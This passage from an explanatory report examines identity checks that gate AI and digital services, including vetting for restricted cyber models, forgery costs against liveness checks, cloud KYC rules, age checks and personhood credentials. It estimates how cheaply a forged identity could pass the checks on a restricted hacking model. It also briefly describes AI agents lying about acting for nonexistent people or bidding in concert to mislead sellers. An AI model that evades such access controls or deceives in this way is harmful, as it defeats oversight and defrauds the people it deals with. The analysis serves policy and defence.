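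The announcement matters to a country deciding how much to rely on one method, though it is not evidence that anyone can forge a passport or an Aadhaar code today, and it doesn't make clear whether the weaknesses concern signatures. Each time a detector fails, it lets through one forgery, whereas if someone could work out an issuer's private key, they could sign any name with any face, and every verifier would accept it.

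Weak encryption is a separate danger, because criminals can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have a way to break the encryption. People keep the same fingerprints for life and can't replace them as they would a stolen password, so operators of biometric registers have more reason than most to adopt stronger encryption early.

UIDAI had announced plans to adopt post-quantum cryptography before the December news. "We are going to work on, or we are implementing, post-quantum cryptography," Mishra said in September, so it is unclear how far the work had got. He said that systems based on public and private keys could become vulnerable between 2029 and 2031. The change is one of the priorities in a ten-year technology plan that a UIDAI committee drew up over four months. UIDAI does not appear to have published a completion date.

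The government may since have added some urgency. On the same day as the companies' statement, the Indian news site Prabhasakshi (2026) reported in Hindi that the government had told Aadhaar and the National Payments Corporation of India to upgrade their encryption. It also gave 2029 as the target for making India's banking, telecoms and defence networks safe against quantum computers. This is a single news report, so the details of the instruction are uncertain. If the target also covers Aadhaar, it falls at the start of the period Mishra considers risky and about two years after the date Anthropic and OpenAI have set for themselves.

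MojeID, a Czech digital identity service, has added post-quantum protection to its login service and phone app and plans to add more (Liang, 2026, *MojeID introduces post‑quantum digital identity security, with more to come*). An online service can update its software for everyone at once, which is much easier than replacing documents that people already hold.

Post-quantum signatures are a particular problem for Aadhaar's printed QR codes because they would take up most of the space. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes. A signature made with ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum method, needs at least 2,420, which would leave about 530 bytes for the holder's details and photograph. UIDAI might have to drop the photograph, use a method with shorter signatures, or move people to the app. The photograph lets a shopkeeper check that the code belongs to the person carrying it.

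If an old signature method became forgeable, issuing new credentials would not be enough, because a forger could backdate a credential in the old format. Verifiers would also have to stop accepting the old format. Passports are commonly valid for ten years, so a country that switched in 2029 would have to either replace millions of valid passports or trust the old signatures until 2039.

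## What do forgeries mean for AI rules that rely on identity checks?

Companies and governments increasingly restrict AI by checking who is using it, but few of these checks rely on signed credentials yet. Most require a photograph of an identity card and a selfie, and generative AI can imitate both. The risk depends on what the customer has to prove. Forged faces are a serious problem for age checks on chatbots but hardly affect a rule about where a company's parent has its headquarters.

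| Rule or proposal | Position in December 2026 | What someone must prove | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to restricted AI models | AI companies run their own programmes | A name and, at higher levels, a professional record | A false or borrowed identity |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | A 2024 US proposal has no final rule; a separate US rule took effect in November 2026 | A name and nationality, or a company's parent | A forged domestic identity, or a false ownership record |
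| Age checks for chatbots | Practice varies by company and country | Being above a certain age | Any adult's face |
| Personhood credentials | Mostly a proposal | Being one real person who has not enrolled before | An invented person, or a second enrolment |
| Identification of AI agents | Early proposals | That a real person answers for the agent | A stolen, rented or falsely issued credential |

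### Identity checks for restricted models

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, with safeguards that limit what it will do in areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted customers, who apply through one programme for cybersecurity and another for life sciences, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetting therefore determines who can use the abilities that safeguards restrict in the public version.

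*Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic help article, described the cybersecurity programme's three tiers in October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software. Red Team Access, for up to 75 people in an organisation, covers authorised attacks that test the organisation's own systems. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Firms in any tier need separate approval to use the models for client work.

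The lowest tier requires much less proof than the others. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, a description of their work and basic account security. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of a client or a completed test.

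Anthropic's pages differ on whether an individual can get Mythos. The product page mentions only vetted organisations, but the help article lists Mythos in every tier and says individuals can join the lowest. If the help article is right, one person with a convincing ID, a selfie and a plausible account of their job could get the restricted model, with its safeguards loosened for defensive work.

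Persona, which analysed 27 million failed selfies, carries out Anthropic's identity checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says applicants must have the physical document in hand, and that the company refuses scans, photocopies and digital IDs, including mobile driving licences. Refusing scans blocks some of the cheapest forgeries. Refusing mobile licences is harder to justify on security grounds, because software can verify a mobile licence's signature but has to judge a plastic card from a picture. Applicants get several attempts, which helps both forgers and honest people with blurry photographs. Anthropic began asking some ordinary Claude users for the same evidence in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*.

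OpenAI announced checks of government ID in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity work requires individuals to pass an ID check and know-your-customer screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 2026, these individuals have also needed a physical security key, a small device designed so that the secret it holds can't be copied.

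The key makes it much harder to steal an approved account, but it doesn't stop a forger from opening an account and registering their own key. Account recovery is a weak point of many identity systems, and OpenAI has made it strict. Users who lose their keys need a recovery code and must then wait 48 hours, and support staff cannot override the process. Someone who loses every key and code may lose the account permanently.

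Identity checks can also fail without a forgery. In 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak accounts and told their owners to reapply. It did not say how many accounts were affected, or whether any belonged to people who should have failed the check.

### Can AI defeat the checks that restrict it?

Critics can argue that these rules become less effective as AI improves, even if nobody ever leaks a restricted model. The identity checks that control access to such a model depend on pictures, and public image generators make better pictures every year. Keeping Mythos away from the public does nothing to restrict those generators.

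Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argued much of this in *Personhood credentials* (2024), before the current programmes existed. They warned that AI could fake a selfie of someone holding a matching driving licence, and urged standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks unsupported by other evidence. Two of the three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI.

The companies reply that an identity check doesn't have to be perfect. OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk in combination with other safeguards. The defence is that a check makes misuse more expensive, leaves evidence, and works alongside vetting of organisations and monitoring of what customers do.

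The American tests give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a forger invents a person, so that the face on the card matches the face on the screen, and must get past both a document check and liveness detection. If the two checks fail independently:

chance of passing = forgeries accepted by the document check × attacks accepted by liveness detection

At their 2025 error rates, the chance of getting past both Microblink's document check and Paravision's liveness detection is 0.88% × 1.7%, or about 1 in 6,700. With Incode's products for both, the chance is roughly 13.8% × 14%, or about 1 in 52. At $15 per forged document, the price Das and colleagues gave for OnlyFake, a success would cost about $100,000 in documents in the first case and $780 in the second. These figures are illustrative because the tests used neither $15 pictures nor injected video, and Incode says it has since improved its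 liveness software.

A cost of $780 would put off the kind of fraudster police described in Ahmedabad, where a typical loan was worth less than $600, but not a group planning to break into a large company. The analogy with banking fails here because a bank loses a limited sum on each false account and can absorb a few, whereas an attacker may need only one approved account on a powerful hacking model.

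Forgers also need AI less than the argument about self-defeating rules implies. Most of the injected video that Persona caught showed real people, some of whom were paid. Adler and colleagues note that criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their own passports. Even perfect deepfake detection would not stop criminals from using genuine images like these. The public evidence suggests that AI adds to a problem that borrowed and stolen identities had already created, although the best AI forgeries are the least likely to have been discovered.

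The evidence from an identity check is useful but can mislead. An investigator gets a name, a face, a device and a payment. The name leads to a victim if the identity was stolen, or to someone who may know little about the buyer if it was rented. The device and the payment are more likely to lead to the culprit.

Vetting organisations is the strongest part of the defence because it doesn't depend on images. For its higher tiers, Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certifier's directory, and says that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An image generator cannot add a firm to those records, just as it cannot add a person to UIDAI's register, so an attacker would have to impersonate a real firm, buy one, or register one and wait a year.

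Insiders remain a risk, as they were in the Indian and Pakistani frauds. An approved firm can give Red Team Access to as many as 75 people, and Anthropic mostly has to trust the firm to choose them well. Anthropic requires these firms to run background checks, use organisation-controlled devices and replace access keys at least every seven days.

Monitoring can still catch obvious attacks by a forger who has passed the identity check. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although some approved customers are exempt from storage. OpenAI still blocks some requests from approved users. But security work is hard to monitor without knowing who is doing it. Probing a hospital's network for weaknesses looks much the same whether or not the hospital hired the tester, so monitoring has to rely partly on what the customer said when applying for access.

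An imperfect identity check is a reasonable defence where each forgery does limited damage. If a single misuse of a model could cause severe harm, protection has to come mainly from organisational vetting and monitoring, and a photograph of an identity card adds little.

### Duties on companies that run image generators

Governments could instead try to stop forgeries at the tools used to make them. India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that offer generative tools must now take reasonable technical measures to stop users making false documents, and must label synthetic content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, but this duty covers synthetic media in general, not identity documents specifically.

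Refusals work best against obvious requests, such as one for a complete passport. But a forger may only want to replace one line of text in a photograph of a card. In Korshunov's competition, small text changes were the forgeries that no software could detect better than chance. To block these edits, the company running the generator would have to recognise the card in the uploaded picture and refuse to edit it, even for people who wanted to hide their address before sending a copy to a landlord.

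Marks that identify images as AI-generated help only if the forger uses a generator that adds them, the mark survives, and the bank looks for it. If each of these happened half the time, independently, marks would expose one in eight AI-made cards. A mark stored with the file disappears when the forger photographs the screen, while one hidden in the pixels may survive. A missing mark doesn't show whether a card is forged, since genuine photographs don't have one either.

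Public model weights are the main limit on both duties. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the company's refusals, and Adler and colleagues note that users of some open-source models can delete the watermarking step from the code. A law can still apply to the company that published the weights, or to a website that runs the model for customers, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Neither duty would cover forgers who combine a template with ordinary editing software, as Vinogradov thinks OnlyFake may have done.

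Such duties probably work best against casual forgers, such as a teenager who wants to look older to a website. Organised sellers of forged documents have more reason to learn to run a model privately.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Training or running a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, which many developers rent from cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal (Justia, 2024) relied on two presidential orders and aimed to create a "know-your-customer program" like those that banks run. Providers would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment sources, email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and details of their ultimate owners, according to *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues). The proposal also covered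 the training of large models that could help in malicious cyber activity.

A forger could have avoided the checks designed for foreigners by posing as an American, for example with one of the fake American driving licences that OnlyFake sold. To prevent this, the provider would have needed a reliable way to identify Americans too, and the United States has no national identity card.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal but argued that the measures would be ineffective. Other commenters told the department that the rules would push honest AI developers towards foreign providers, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some also objected to the cost because they already had their own measures against misuse.

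The law firm Akin Gump expected a final rule to follow, but the Department of Commerce does not appear to have issued one. In AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still treated the final rule as yet to come in its 2026 *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*.

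The department took a different approach to computing power on 19 November 2026, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

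The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

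This rule depends on who owns the customer, so AI-generated faces hardly matter to it. The relevant forgery is a shell company with a false ownership record. A generated certificate might fool a clerk who looks only at the document, but not one who looks up the company in an official register, unless the register lists a false owner. Checking an identity card against a register has the same advantage and limit. The licence requirement also depends on what the supplier knows, so a good enough false record could leave an honest supplier unaware that it needed a licence.

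### Age checks for chatbots and companions

Age is the easiest of these claims to fake with a generated face. A service that estimates age from a selfie does not compare the face with any record, so a forger can use the face of any adult, including one who has never existed. Liveness detection is the only obstacle, and the forger does not have to impersonate a real person who could report the fraud.

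Many providers offer this, including most of those in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, a study of age checks for European adult websites. A check against an identity document is stronger because it ties the age to an officially recorded birth date. OpenAI uses its document check this way for Daybreak and refuses anyone whose verification shows they are under 18.

California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies extra duties towards users they know to be minors but does not require them to check everyone's age. The GUARD Act, a stricter bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would require age verification and bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

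A signed credential could prove that someone is over 18 without revealing their name, as UIDAI's app is meant to do. It would block an invented face because the issuer has no record of that person. It would not stop a child from borrowing a parent's unlocked phone or having an older brother sit in front of the camera, neither of which requires AI.

An imperfect identity check makes more sense for keeping children out than for restricting access to hacking models. If a check stops 90 per cent of the children who try to get round it, its failures mainly affect the 10 per cent who get through. The risk is that someone packages the forgery method as a free app, which would raise every child's chance of success at once.

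### Credentials that prove someone is a person

Some rules don't require a name or an age. A social network that wants to limit fake accounts only needs to know that each account belongs to a real person who doesn't already have many others. Adler and colleagues proposed a personhood credential for this purpose, which would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are.

Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to connect the person's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services share their records. Issuers could be governments or private bodies, and the design does not require biometrics. A state could, for example, offer one credential to each person with a tax number.

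One way to meet both conditions is for the person's phone to hold a secret number, *k*, and to use it to calculate a separate pseudonym for each service:

pseudonym = *F*(*k*, name of the service)

*F* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same pseudonym on one website, so the website can count their accounts or ban them permanently. They get a different pseudonym on another website, and nobody can link the two. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that *k* belongs to a credential the issuer signed but doesn't reveal which one.

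Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls access. The limit on each person is then:

most accounts per person = number of issuers the service accepts × accounts allowed per credential

A website that accepted credentials from five issuers and allowed three accounts per credential would limit each person to 15 accounts. Adler and colleagues note that nearly 18 million bot-generated comments compromised a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation. Under that limit, with one comment per account, posting them would have required credentials from a minimum of about 1.2 million people.

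The scheme relies on two things that, according to the paper, AI cannot do: pass as a person offline and break the best cryptography. The second limit looks less certain than it did in 2024, given the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, although issuers can move to post-quantum standards.

A credential shows that its holder is a real person only if enrolment has an offline step. Adler and colleagues would accept a passport as evidence, because its holder must have met the government's requirements in person. This works if the issuer reads the passport's chip and checks that the applicant is its owner. If the issuer accepts a photograph of the passport and a selfie, a forger faces the same checks as when opening a bank account and can get a genuine credential for an invented person.

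The one-per-person limit also works only as well as the issuer's deduplication. If each of the roughly 475,000 Aadhaar numbers that UIDAI cancelled as duplicates had carried a credential, about that many people could have held an extra one, which would hardly have helped anyone who wanted millions of fake accounts. Invented people are a greater danger because deduplication doesn't catch them. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems, describes an existing scheme that treats the iris as conclusive proof that someone is unique. That scheme would need good protection against the generated irises that detectors in the 2023 competition mostly missed until they had trained on similar ones.

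Real people can also lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots, if a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential. They recommend expiry dates and regular re-authentication. The alleged fake health camps near Delhi suggest that organised groups can also exploit real people by deceiving them.

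### Privacy, exclusion and power

The privacy protection in personhood credentials makes fraud harder to trace. A national register can link failed attempts across services, but a website that accepts these credentials can only ban a forger permanently from its own service. It cannot warn other websites, and the issuer cannot see how a false credential has been used. This trade-off is deliberate, and it is more suitable for discussion forums than for banks.

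Privacy advocates may still doubt that these credentials keep users anonymous. Websites can track people through their browsers whatever credential they use, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest service could trick users into uploading their identity cards, supposedly to renew the credential. People who fear that a government will link their words to their names may also keep quiet, even if the mathematics prevents it. The proposed safeguards are independent audits, published software and strict limits on what issuers store. These make abuse easier to discover, but most users would still have to trust that the system protects their anonymity.

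The second objection is exclusion. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to an estimate Adler and colleagues cite, and 3.3 billion lack a digital identity they can use for online transactions. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers could accept other kinds of proof, services could reserve the credential for optional extras, and new issuers might reach people whom existing systems leave out. India gives reason for caution, since people there lost rations even though the law promised them alternatives. A website that began by giving verified accounts a small advantage could also end up ignoring unverified ones.

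Issuers would also gain power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a private issuer could favour websites that suited its business. Governments have restricted Worldcoin, a private scheme, over its data collection, although some later lifted the restrictions.

Having many issuers answers this objection but makes forgery easier, because a forger can choose the weakest. If a website accepts five issuers, and four of them each wrongly enrol 1 per cent of forgers while the fifth wrongly enrols 14 per cent, a forger who tries all five has about a 17 per cent chance of getting at least one credential (1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.86). Websites could drop careless issuers only if somebody measured and published their error rates, and few issuers of any kind of identity do that now.

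### Who answers for an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that acts for someone, for example by booking a hotel or negotiating a sale. Adler and colleagues describe a form of deception specific to agents, in which the agent admits that it is an AI but claims to act for a person who does not exist. A personhood credential could show that the agent acts for some real person. If the agent cheats, the website can suspend that person's credential, which also stops them from sending other agents.

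The credential could also show that one person controls several agents. In an online auction, for example, someone might use many agents to make low bids and persuade the seller that an item is worth little. Adler and colleagues think even a voluntary system would put pressure on dishonest users, because people with nothing to hide would verify their agents and anyone who didn't would look suspicious.

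A person who loses money to an AI agent may want to sue its owner, and for that they need the owner's name, not just the knowledge that somebody is responsible. Adler and colleagues accept that a fuller system for identifying agents and their owners will probably be necessary. For payments and contracts, it would have to show who the owner is and what they allowed the agent to do.

UIDAI's chairman, Mishra, has predicted that people will delegate authentication to AI agents within three years, but Kanchwala's account of his remarks includes no technical design. Gupta proposed giving agents narrow permissions and thought companies could eventually offer this as a service to other developers.

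Delegating tasks to an AI agent conflicts with Aadhaar's face authentication, which checks for a living person that an agent acting alone cannot supply. If the agent sent a stored video of its owner, it would be carrying out an injection attack with the owner's permission, and software that accepted the video would have to accept a criminal's too. Agents would instead need a signed permission, limited in purpose, value and duration, that the owner issues after authenticating in person. Forgers would then target the step where the owner grants the permission, or the phone that holds the signing key.

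A wrongly issued permission would also do more harm than a single false authentication, because the agent could use it repeatedly without its supposed owner being involved. A short expiry date and an alert for each use would limit the damage. Alerts matter because in many of the frauds on public record, the victim was the first to notice. But they are hard to reconcile with UIDAI's long-term ambition, which Mishra described as becoming so much a part of the infrastructure that "you shouldn't even be aware" of it.
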